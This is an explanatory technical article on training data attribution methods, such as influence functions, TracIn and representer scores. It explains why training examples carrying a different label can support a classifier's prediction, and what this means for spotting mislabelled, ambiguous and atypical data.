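# Why training examples from other classes can support a prediction, and what this shows about mislabelled and atypical data

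## How is a training example's support for a prediction measured?

Influence attribution, or training data attribution, is a family of methods that trace a model's prediction back to its training data. Each method scores a training example by how much it helped or hurt the model's prediction on one test example. Researchers use the scores to explain predictions and to look for errors in datasets. Many of the training examples that most help a model recognise a cat are other pictures of cats, but some of the strongest helpers have a different label. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes such a case in a task of distinguishing dogs from fish. Readers need to know what the score measures before they can interpret such a case as a labelling error or a flaw in the scoring.

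A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might learn to sort photographs into cats, dogs and trucks from training photographs that each have a recorded label. For a new photograph of a cat, the model computes one number per class, the class score, and converts the scores into probabilities, such as 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit a given label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of that label, so for "cat" it is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If the model had given cat a probability of 0.90, the loss would be about 0.11.

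The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent trains the model by moving the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the training loss.

### Removing one example

The most direct measure of influence comes from a counterfactual: what would the loss on the test photograph be if one training example had been absent? Leave-one-out retraining answers this literally. Someone trains the model on all the data, trains it again without example $z_i$, and compares the two losses on the test example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, write the score as

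$$I(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters after training on everything and $\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training without $z_i$. If the cat photograph has a loss of 0.36 with the training example and 0.38 without it, the score is +0.02. The example lowered the loss, which makes it a supporter. An example that raised the loss has a negative score and is an opponent. A cross-class supporter is a supporter whose recorded label differs from the label in the test loss.

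Scoring a whole training set this way takes one training run per example, plus one on the full data. For CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, that means 50,001 runs. Even then, the scores would be unreliable, because training is partly random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same dataset can yield different models when the starting parameters or the order of the data change. The effect of one photograph among 50,000 can easily be smaller than that variation. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating one example's influence to within a standard deviation of σ takes a number of runs that grows at least as fast as 1/σ².

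Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method that needs less compute, which they call downsampling and credit to Feldman and Zhang. It trains a few thousand models on random subsets, each containing about 70% of the training data. An example's score is the average test loss of the models trained without it minus the average test loss of those trained with it. Every model helps score every training example, so 4,000 models were enough for CIFAR-10. The score estimates an example's average influence over many possible training runs, not its influence on one finished model.

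Removing one example at a time also underestimates the support from near-duplicates, however many times the model is retrained. If the training set holds two near-identical photographs, deleting one barely changes the prediction because the other remains. Both then score close to zero, even when removing the pair would change the prediction a great deal.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removal without any retraining. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern classifiers. Instead of deleting an example, they give it a little extra weight ε in the training loss and ask how the best-fitting parameters would shift. Calculus gives the rate of that shift as $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$, where $\nabla L(z_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average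 training loss. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss converts the shift in parameters into a change in test loss. Since each of the $n$ training examples starts with weight $1/n$, removing one amounts to setting ε to $-1/n$, and the estimated leave-one-out score is

$$I_{\text{IF}}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i).$$

The test gradient $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ shows which parameter changes would raise or lower the loss on the test photograph. It is the same for every training example, and it is close to zero when the model gives the label a probability near 1.

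The training gradient $\nabla L(z_i)$ describes how the loss on the training example changes with the model's parameters. It tends to be large when the model fits that example poorly, so such examples can have an unusually large influence on many predictions at once.

The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ accounts for all the other training data. It scales down parameter changes in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because even a small change there would worsen the fit to many examples. It scales up changes in flat directions, which have little effect on the fit. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of the example.

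Logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, shows the factors separately. With labels $y$ equal to +1 or −1 and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\; y_{\text{test}}\, y_i \;\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^{\top}x_{\text{test}})\;\sigma(-y_i\theta^{\top}x_i)\; x_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}x_i .$$

The two σ terms are the probabilities the model gives to the wrong label for the test input and the training input. They are always positive, so they affect only the size of the score. The score's sign depends on whether the labels agree and on the sign of the last product, which compares the two inputs after the curvature correction.

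Koh and Liang tried this with a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian the last product cannot be negative either, and every training 7 supports the label of a test 7 while every training 1 counts against it. With the inverse Hessian, many training 7s counted against it too, so even in a model this simple, an example's label alone does not determine whether it supports a prediction. One training 7 was so unlike the test digit under the model that training on it made the label 7 less likely for the test image.

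The textbook derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, with a single minimum, and that training has reached it. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, and their Hessians may have no usable inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the common remedy, which is to replace $H$ with the related Gauss-Newton matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal (damping) so that an inverse exists. Mlodozeniec and colleagues have since derived influence functions without assuming convexity, as a limit of differentiating through the training steps. Influence estimates match retraining closely for logistic regression but are much less reliable for deep networks.

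The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ once for each test example and then multiplying it by each training gradient. Influence functions remain the foundation of most attribution methods, according to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), which offers an alternative for text generators.

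### Gradient dot products and TracIn

A simpler score leaves the Hessian out altogether and takes the inner product of the two gradients:

$$I_{\text{GD}}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\nabla L(z_i).$$

One small step of gradient descent on $z_i$, with step size η, changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z_i)$, and so changes the test loss by approximately $-\eta$ times this gradient dot product. A positive dot product therefore means that one more step on the training example would lower the test loss. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compare the dot product with the gradient cosine, which divides it by the lengths of both gradients. The division keeps the sign but removes the advantage of training examples with large gradients, which can change the ranking completely.

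A dot product at the end of training describes only the finished model. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, wanted the effect of an example over the whole of training. In the ideal version of their method, TracIn, they would record the test loss before and after every step that uses $z_i$ and add up the reductions. If each step uses a single example, the totals for all training examples sum exactly to the drop in test loss from the start of training to the end. Recording every step for every test example is impractical, so the working version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that engineers save at intervals during training:

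$$\text{TracIn}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_t),$$

with $\theta_t$ the parameters at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ the step size at that time. Suppose there are two checkpoints, a step size of 0.1 at both, and dot products of 2.0 and −0.5. The score is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The example helped early in training and hurt later, and on balance TracIn counts it as a supporter.

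TracIn and leave-one-out retraining measure different things, so their results can differ without either being wrong. If a training set contains two copies of a photograph, TracIn gives each copy credit for the training steps that used it, but deleting one copy and retraining has almost no effect on the prediction because the other copy remains.

### Kernel attribution

Kernel methods start from the class score instead of the loss. A kernel is a function $k(x, x_i)$ that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel machine predicts by adding a constant $b$ to a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples, $b + \sum_i a_i\,k(x, x_i)$. If a neural network can be written in this form, each training example's contribution to a class score is one term of the sum.

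Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, do this for the last layer of a network. Let $f_i$ be the list of features that the earlier layers compute for training example $i$, and $f_{\text{test}}$ the same for the test example. If training includes a penalty λ on the squared size of the last layer's weights and has settled at a point where the gradient for that layer is zero, those weights must equal a weighted sum of the training features. The score for class $j$ is then

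$$\text{score}_j(x_{\text{test}}) = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, f_i^{\top} f_{\text{test}}, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\, r_i .$$

For cross-entropy, $r_i$ is the residual, which is the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. If a training photograph labelled cat gets probabilities of 0.70 for cat and 0.25 and 0.05 for the other two classes, its residual is (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05). The photograph's weight is positive for the cat score and negative for the other two. An example that the model fits perfectly has a residual of zero and contributes nothing.

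Other work extends the idea to the whole network. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Pedro Domingos argued that a trained model in effect compares a new input with every stored training example and adds up the results. Under his kernel, two inputs are similar if the model's gradients for them were similar during training, even if the inputs look nothing alike. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023), by Bell, Geyer and colleagues, replaced the approximation with an exact sum for classifiers trained in steps of ordinary size, provided that the untrained model gives the same output for every input. On a small three-class problem, the sum matched the network's outputs to machine precision.

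Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, fit a kernel machine to imitate a finished network and define the attribution for class $c$ as

$$A(x, x_i)^c = W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x, x_i) + \frac{b_c}{N}.$$

Here κ is the similarity, $W_{c,i}$ is the learned weight of example $i$ for class $c$, and $b_c/N$ is the equal share of the constant $b_c$ given to each of the $N$ training examples. The attributions over the training set add up to the kernel machine's score for the class. The preferred κ compares gradients of the class scores, which don't depend on a test label. The method can therefore attribute the scores of all classes for an unlabelled photograph, whereas a loss-based score needs a label first.

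A training example can raise a class score without reducing the loss, because probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, an example that adds the same amount to all three scores leaves every probability unchanged. An example that raises the cat score therefore supports "cat" only if its contributions to the other scores do not cancel the gain.

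### Self-influence

Any of the loss-based scores can use the same example as both the training example and the test example. This gives the example's self-influence, $I(z_i, z_i)$, which is its effect on its own loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd call it memorization. If influence is measured by retraining, self-influence is how much the loss on the example would rise if the model had never trained on it. If influence is measured by the gradient dot product, self-influence is the squared length of the example's gradient, so it is never negative.

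An example's self-influence is high when the rest of the training data does not predict its label. If a photograph of a car is labelled "truck", everything a model learns from the other photographs favours "car", and only training on that photograph pushes it towards "truck". Pruthi and colleagues therefore expect mislabelled examples to have high self-influence, so they sort training sets by self-influence to bring these examples to the top.

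### Which sign means support?

Here, a positive score marks a supporter, an example that lowers the test loss. Papers use different sign conventions, sometimes with formulas that look the same. Koh and Liang's basic quantity is the change in test loss when an example gains weight, so a helpful example has a negative score. When they compare their estimates with retraining, they multiply by $-1/n$, which makes the scores of helpful examples positive.

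| Source | What the score describes | A positive score means |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | test loss as the example gains weight | opponent ("harmful") |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | test loss as the example gains weight | opponent ("harmful") |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | test loss without the example, minus test loss with it | supporter ("proponent") |
| Pruthi and colleagues | reduction in test loss during training | supporter ("proponent") |
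| Yeh and colleagues | contribution to one class score | raises that class score ("excitatory") |

Some methods rank training examples by the size of their influence, ignoring its sign. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, for example, ranks them by the absolute change in their loss. This is enough to find influential text, but it does not by itself distinguish examples that support a prediction from those that oppose it.

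### True label or predicted label?

"A different label from the test example" is ambiguous whenever the model makes a mistake, because the true label (in practice, the one recorded in the test set) then differs from the label the model predicts. The loss can be computed with either label, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the test label "need not be" the true one. Hanawa and colleagues pair each test input with the model's prediction, since they want to explain why the model answered as it did. When they check whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the same class, they therefore compare its label with the prediction.

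Suppose the model mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog, giving probabilities of 0.30 to cat, 0.60 to dog and 0.10 to truck. The table shows invented results of leaving out three training photographs, one at a time.

| Label of the photograph left out | New probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Score for the true label, cat | Score for the predicted label, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.29, 0.58, 0.13 | +0.034, cross-class supporter | +0.034, same-class supporter |
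| cat | 0.27, 0.59, 0.14 | +0.105, same-class supporter | +0.017, cross-class supporter |
| dog | 0.32, 0.57, 0.11 | −0.065, opponent | +0.051, same-class supporter |

The first photograph helps the model rule out "truck", which raises the probabilities of both cat and dog. It is a cross-class supporter of the true label and an ordinary supporter of the predicted one. The second is the opposite case. The third reverses its role entirely, because it helps the model towards its wrong answer. The same reversal occurs in kernel attribution. Pruthi and colleagues observe that, on a misclassified example, the training points that Yeh and colleagues call excitatory behave like opponents, because they raise the score of the wrong class.

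When the prediction is correct, the true label and the predicted label are the same, so either can be used. But people often want explanations for misclassified examples, and a count of cross-class supporters for these is hard to interpret unless the label used is stated. Mixing the two labels is worse. If a model mistakes a cat for a dog, someone who computes scores from the loss on "cat" but compares the training labels with "dog" will report ordinary cat photographs as cross-class supporters.

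### Four kinds of unusual example

A training example that unexpectedly supports a prediction may be faulty, or it may be unusual in some other way. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes mislabelled examples, outliers and atypical examples. Ambiguous examples are a fourth kind.

A mislabelled example has the wrong label, such as a photograph of a car marked "truck", though the picture itself may be ordinary. Real labelling errors tend to occur between classes that look alike, so annotators are more likely to mistake a car for a truck than for a dog.

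An ambiguous example fits more than one class, so its label can be defensible but incomplete. Yeh and colleagues found such examples when they investigated why a network had misclassified an antelope as a deer. Many training photographs showed an antelope with another animal but were labelled only as the other animal.

An atypical example has the right label but looks unlike most of its class, such as a car photographed from directly overhead.

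An anomalous example has a corrupted input or is a different kind of data from the rest of the dataset. A heavily pixelated image of a cat is anomalous even if its label, "cat", is correct. A photograph of a dog is anomalous in a collection of handwritten digits.

Atypical and anomalous examples are the easiest to confuse, since both look unlike the rest of the data. Seedat and colleagues distinguish them by whether the process that generates the data could have produced the example. It would occasionally produce a car seen from overhead, but never a dog in a set of digits. Anomalous examples are candidates for filtering, whereas atypical ones are valid data that should not necessarily be removed, and it may even be worth collecting more of them. Self-influence alone cannot make this distinction, because a model trained on the rest of the data may predict the label of an overhead car almost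 as poorly as it predicts a wrong label.

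## How often do the strongest supporters carry another label?

The rate depends on the score and the model. Hanawa and colleagues found that the top-ranked training example's label differed from the predicted one in about 63% of cases under influence functions, but in fewer than 1% under the gradient cosine. Both figures describe only the strongest supporter, and a ranking with an example of the predicted class at the top can still have thousands of cross-class supporters below it.

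Most descriptions of influence suggest that the opponents will include examples from other classes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for instance, describes a typical opponent as a training example that the model treats as similar to the test example but that has a different label. Zhu and Cangelosi show cases that fit this description. For a photograph of colt's foot, a yellow wildflower, the top supporters had similar colours and flower shapes, while the opponents included common dandelions and clematis. For a photograph of a samosa, the top supporters were other samosas. These examples come without a count of how often the pattern holds, and the description doesn't cover training examples that have a different label and that the model also treats as dissimilar.

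### Dogs that support "fish"

Koh and Liang found such examples in a task with two classes. They trained two models on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One was a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as it can from the nearest examples, with a kernel that compared raw pixels. The other was Inception v3, a pre-trained image network. They retrained only its top layer, which amounts to logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers compute. They then picked one photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly and estimated how much each training image influenced each model's prediction for it.

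For the support vector machine, a training image's influence fell with its pixel distance from the test photograph, to almost nothing for distant images. Nearby images of fish mostly helped and nearby images of dogs mostly hurt, much as if the model had chosen the most common label among the closest training images.

Pixel distance mattered much less for the Inception network. Its two most helpful images shared the distinctive look of a clownfish, while the support vector machine's resembled the test photograph only superficially. Both fish and dog images could help or hurt the prediction, and some of the most helpful were dogs that the model represented very differently from the test fish. This is consistent with the earlier formula for logistic regression, in which differing labels and a negative similarity multiply to give a positive score.

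The network classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly, so a failing model does not explain why dogs were among the supporters. But Koh and Liang analysed only one test photograph in this way and did not report how many of its supporters were dogs. The experiment therefore shows that strong cross-class supporters occur among influence estimates, but not how common they are.

### The identical class test

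Hanawa and colleagues made the first systematic count. In their identical class test, a score passes on a test input if the training example it ranks highest has the label the model predicts. The success rate is the share of test inputs that pass, so one minus that rate is how often the strongest supporter has a label other than the predicted one.

They ran the test on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using logistic regression and neural networks. For each combination, they trained a model on part of the training data, drew 500 test inputs at random and scored every training example against each input. They repeated this ten times. On average, influence functions passed on 37.2% of the inputs, the gradient dot product on 70.1% and the gradient cosine on 99.6%. Relative influence, which divides influence function scores by the lengths of the curvature-corrected gradients, passed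 on 77.9%.

The averages cover results that differ widely, as this selection shows. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and AG News is a set of news articles in four categories.

| Data and model | Rate expected by chance | Influence function | Relative influence | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neural network | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
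| CIFAR-10, neural network | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AG News, neural network | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| AG News, logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the neural networks in the table, the top example chosen by influence functions matched the predicted label no more often than chance. On the two ten-class image sets, about nine in ten of the strongest supporters had a different label from the prediction. If these supporters helped by teaching the model a contrast with a particular class, we would expect a pattern in which classes came up. The chance-level rate suggests that they help in a cruder way.

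### A few examples with very large gradients

Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to a small number of training examples. The gradient dot product and the influence function can both be written as a dot product of two vectors, one for the test example and one for the training example. For the gradient dot product, the vector $\phi$ is the loss gradient. For the influence function it is the gradient multiplied by $H^{-1/2}$, which splits the curvature correction evenly between the two examples. A training example $j$ from the wrong class is certain to outrank a suitable example $i$ whenever

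$$\lVert\phi_i\rVert < \lVert\phi_j\rVert\,\cos(\phi_{\text{test}},\phi_j),$$

because the cosine for example $i$ cannot exceed 1.

Suppose a test photograph of a cat has a vector of length 1. A training photograph of another cat also has a vector of length 1, and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.9. A training photograph of a truck has a vector of length 50, but its cosine with the test vector is only 0.05. The dot products are 0.9 for the cat and 2.5 for the truck, so the truck ranks first even though its vector is almost perpendicular to the test vector.

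On CIFAR-10 with the neural network, very few training images had such long vectors, but almost all the top-scoring images were among them. The same few images scored highest for test images of many different classes. The gradient cosine divides out the vector lengths and did not favour these images.

Length cannot be the whole explanation. Relative influence also divides it out, yet its success rate on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.12 and 0.13. With logistic regression on the same images, the plain gradient dot product passed every time, while the influence function passed on 0.09 of the inputs. The two scores use the same gradients and differ only in the curvature correction, so in this case the correction must bring other classes to the top. Counting classes cannot show whether this happens because the correction describes the effect of training more accurately or because the inverse Hessian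 is poorly estimated.

The near-perfect record of the gradient cosine has a simple source, which Hanawa and colleagues derive for logistic regression. There the gradient cosine of two examples is a product,

$$\cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x'),$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the residuals and $x$ and $x'$ the inputs. A residual is negative or zero at the recorded label and positive or zero everywhere else. Two examples with the same label therefore have residuals whose signs match in every position, and the first cosine cannot be negative. When the labels differ it can be, which pushes many examples from other classes down the ranking. A comparison of randomly drawn pairs of CIFAR-10 images showed a similar pattern in a neural network.

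Cross-class supporters can still be common. The gradient cosine has the same sign as the gradient dot product, so both scores have the same cross-class supporters but rank them differently. A success rate of 0.996 means that an example from another class almost never ranks first, but any number could rank second or lower.

The count also depends on how fine the classes are. In a companion experiment, the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, which might put cats and frogs under one label. They trained models on the merged classes and checked whether the top-ranked training example came from the same original class as the test input. The gradient cosine passed on 0.753 of the inputs on average, the gradient dot product on 0.403 and influence functions on 0.309. So even the gradient cosine ranked an example from a different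 original class first in about a quarter of cases. Many of these examples would have counted as cross-class supporters if the labels had been finer.

### Later counts

Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024) made a second count for image classifiers in *DualXDA*, using 4,000 test images and applying influence functions to the last layer only. The success rate was again at chance on MNIST (0.107), but it was 0.835 on CIFAR-10, where Hanawa and colleagues had found 0.10 with a much smaller network. Yolcu and colleagues suspect that the MNIST rate was low because the last layer of that model had too few parameters, though they did not test this. The representer scores of Yeh and colleagues had success rates of 0.763 on MNIST and 0.614 on CIFAR-10, so about 24% and 39% of their top examples had another label.

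On one dataset, the share of influence functions' top-ranked examples that came from another class was 90% in one set-up and about 17% in the other, so no single figure holds for influence functions in general.

For language models, *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) adapts the test by using other properties of the text as labels: the task (out of 66), the source dataset (out of 12), or whether annotators marked a response as safe. One of the scores, LoGra, is a version of influence functions that compresses each gradient into a shorter list of numbers to save memory. With 1,152 numbers per gradient, 72% of LoGra's top examples shared the test example's task, 77% its source and 78% its safety label. With 18,432 numbers, these figures rose to 85%, 86% and 83%. The share of top examples from a different task therefore roughly halved, from 28% to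 15%, only because the gradients lost less detail.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those for image classifiers, because a language model predicts the next words and not the name of the task. An example labelled with a different task may therefore help simply because it contains useful vocabulary or reasoning.

The same experiments also show that a high rate of matching labels is weak evidence that a score measures the effect of training. GTE-Small, a general-purpose model that measures the similarity of texts, uses no information about the language model being studied. Yet it matched the source label in 77% of cases, as often as LoGra with the shorter gradients. The researchers also retrained the language model on 100 random subsets of the data and checked how well each score predicted the resulting losses. On the same data, the rank correlation was about 0.10 for LoGra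 and 0.01 for GTE-Small. Neither is high, but GTE-Small's scores contained almost no information about the effect of training, and the label test did not reveal this.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reaches a similar view from work on image generators. For one generated picture of an automobile, most of the scoring methods it compares ranked mainly automobiles among the top eight training images, but D-TRAK also chose watercraft, aircraft and a dog. A single picture can't show how often this happens. More tellingly, methods that only compare how images look also put plausible automobiles at the top, although they were relatively weak at finding the images whose removal changes the result.

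### Support from the bulk of the training data

A top-ranked example, whatever its label, may account for very little of a prediction. Engel and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of attributions instead. They fitted a kernel machine to imitate ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images per class. For a range of test images, they plotted how much each training image raised or lowered the score of the kernel machine's predicted class.

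In one case the predicted class was truck. Truck images had the highest attributions, but some images from every other class also added to the truck score. Judging by the order of the plots, the test image was probably a horse and its handler in front of a trailer. If so, the network classified it as a horse and only the kernel machine classified it as a truck, which makes the prediction rather untypical.

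In the clearer bird example, the network correctly classified a test image of a bird against a blue sky, and some photographs of planes had high positive attributions for the bird score. Engel and colleagues suggest that planes photographed against a blue sky share features with such birds.

However, the other classes as a whole contributed little to the prediction or counted against it. In one plot, the attributions of birds, dogs, deer and horses varied widely around zero, and their net effect was slightly negative. In another, one frog and one horse strongly raised the score, although frogs and horses on average lowered it a little. When the predicted class was horse, some planes and deer raised the score, but the net effect of each class was again slightly negative.

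One would expect a negative average from training on mutually exclusive classes. For a test photograph of a silver car, the training images of cars raised the car score and lowered the scores of the other classes. But because the average is near zero and the spread is wide, many images still have a positive effect. The nine other classes contain 5,000 images each, so thousands of these images probably raise the predicted class's score, most of them by a tiny amount. Not all would count as cross-class supporters, since raising a class score does not always lower the loss.

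Engel and colleagues never saw a few training images dominate a prediction. Even the images with the highest attributions contributed little compared with the bulk of the data, so they conclude that showing only the top images may mislead. They explain this pattern partly by their kernel, which divides out the lengths of the gradients and so spreads the attribution more evenly. Another kernel could give individual images more weight. They also reject judging a kernel by whether its attributions trace to the correct class, since this does not establish that the kernel behaves like the network it is meant to explain.

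### Nonsense or contrast?

Researchers disagree about what a supporting example from another class means to someone who receives it as an explanation. Hanawa and colleagues consider it a defect. They call it "nonsensical" to explain that an image is a cat "because a similar image I saw in the past was dog." They also argue that such explanations do practical harm, because users will assume the model is wrong and ignore it even when its prediction is right. They cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

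The objection applies only to explanations by similarity, and Hanawa and colleagues accept that other kinds of explanation may need other scores. They present the identical class test as a minimum standard of plausibility, meaning that an explanation should convince its users, and they check separately whether a score depends on the trained model at all. The sentence about the cat is absurd because it presents the dog as a similar image. Koh and Liang's helpful dogs were not similar to the fish in this sense, since the model represented them very differently.

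Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, take the opposite approach and deliberately show cross-class supporters to users. AIDE is a method for selecting training examples as explanations. It estimates influence with influence functions and sorts the examples into four groups, or quadrants, by the sign of their influence and by whether their label matches the prediction. If the model predicts "dog" in a task with dogs and fish, the quadrants are these:

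| | Labelled dog | Labelled fish |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Support: why it is a dog | Support by contrast: why it is not a fish |
| Negative influence | Oppose by contrast: why it might not be a dog | Oppose: why it might be a fish |

AIDE keeps only the examples with unusually strong influence in each quadrant. From these it picks a small set that resemble the test input and don't nearly repeat each other. The quadrants it shows depend on the user's purpose. For a prediction that seems correct, AIDE shows support and support by contrast, so the user can see both sides of the boundary between the classes. For an ambiguous input, it shows support and oppose, which give the evidence for each label. To help the user investigate a wrong prediction, it shows all four.

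Nematov and colleagues describe support by contrast as similar examples of the opposite class, and say that an input more like them would have received the opposite label. That description fits the examples AIDE selects, but not cross-class supporters in general. Because AIDE requires resemblance, it would tend to pass over the most striking dogs in Koh and Liang's experiment, which had very little in common with the test fish.

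In one test case, a network labelled a photograph of a fish as a dog. The supporting dogs and the opposing fish all appeared with people, but the fish in the support-by-contrast group did not. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the network had learned to associate people with dogs, probably because dogs appear with people more often in the training data. They then found other photographs of fish with people that the network had also misclassified. The absence of people in the cross-class supporters helped reveal this association, but nobody retrained the network without those examples to confirm the explanation.

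In that case the fish supported the wrong answer. Nematov and colleagues prove that, with two classes and the usual loss, any example that supports one label for a test input must oppose the other. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, an example with a score of +0.01 for "dog" has a score of −0.04 for "fish". This does not hold with three or more classes, as shown by the earlier example of a photograph that helped to rule out "truck".

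Another of their experiments bears on whether label agreement is a good standard. They planted rules in a collection of text messages that people had labelled as spam or not spam. For one rule they added 110 messages in French, 88 labelled "spam" and 22 labelled "not spam". They then checked whether an explanation for a French test message would list French spam as supporters and the other French messages as opponents. With influence functions, 93% of the listed supporters and 91% of the listed opponents were the planted messages. With relative influence, the figures were 59% and 25%.

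Relative influence did far better than influence functions in the identical class test, but here it missed most of the planted opponents. Nematov and colleagues explain that it discounts examples with a high loss, and the messages that carried or broke the rule had high losses. This shows that a correction that makes explanations look more sensible can leave out examples that shaped the model. It is not direct evidence about cross-class supporters, because the planted messages were supporters from the same class and opponents from the other class.

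Nematov and colleagues asked 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors, to rate one explanation for each of the three purposes. Participants judged support by contrast twice, once for a correct prediction and once for a wrong one, and in 49 of the 66 answers they agreed that it improved their understanding. For ordinary support, they agreed in about nine in ten answers. Everyone agreed with the more general statement that contrast between the groups had helped.

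These are participants' opinions of AIDE, given after an introduction to how it works. The study did not measure whether AIDE helped them better predict the model's behaviour. It also included no rival method, because Nematov and colleagues feared that participants would guess which method they were supposed to prefer. All the tasks had two classes, so "not a fish", for example, could only mean "a dog". With ten classes, a supporter from another class would rule out at most some of the alternatives, and users would need to know which ones.

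## How can an example with another label lower the loss?

Training on a photograph of a dog can change a model's weights in ways that also lower its loss on a test photograph of a fish or a cat. In a model with two classes, this can happen when features are correlated and the model moves weight from one to the other. With three or more classes, it can also happen because training on the dog makes the model assign less probability to a class that is wrong for both photographs.

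### Two classes: compensation between correlated features

In Koh and Liang's logistic regression formula, the sign of a score depends only on the product of the two labels and on the corrected similarity of the inputs, $x_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$. The probabilities of the wrong labels affect only the score's size. An example with the other label is therefore a supporter exactly when the corrected similarity is negative.

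It is not obvious how two inputs with features in common could have a negative similarity. Take an invented model that separates fish (+1) from dogs (−1) by two features, orange colouring and a blue background, which usually occur together in the training data. Let the Hessian be

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.26 & -4.74\\ -4.74 & 5.26\end{pmatrix}.$$

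The 0.9 reflects the correlation between the features. The test fish is orange but has no blue background, so its input is (1, 0). The training dog is slightly orange and stands against a blue sky, so its input is (0.5, 1).

The plain dot product of the inputs is 0.5. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.2 for the fish and 0.4 for the dog, the gradient dot product is −1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.04, which makes the dog an opponent. The influence function replaces the plain dot product with the corrected similarity, which is 5.26 × 0.5 − 4.74 × 1, or about −2.1. The result is about +0.17/n, which makes the dog a supporter.

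A single step of gradient descent on the dog lowers the weights of both its features, in proportion to (−0.5, −1). The influence function instead estimates where the weights would settle once the model had also refitted all the other data. That shift is proportional to (+2.1, −2.9), so the weight on orange rises and the weight on blue falls. The table shows how each shift changes the model's score for "fish", in the same arbitrary units.

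| Photograph (orange, blue) | Gradient step on the dog | Shift after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| the training dog (0.5, 1) | −1.25 | −1.8 |
| a photograph with both features (1, 1) | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| the test fish (1, 0) | −0.5 | +2.1 |

The gradient step lowers the scores of photographs with both features even more than the dog's. Such photographs are common, so this would spoil the fit to much of the training set. Refitting limits the damage by giving less weight to blue and more to orange. The dog's score still falls, but the scores of photographs with both features change less. The test fish's score rises because it has only the orange feature.

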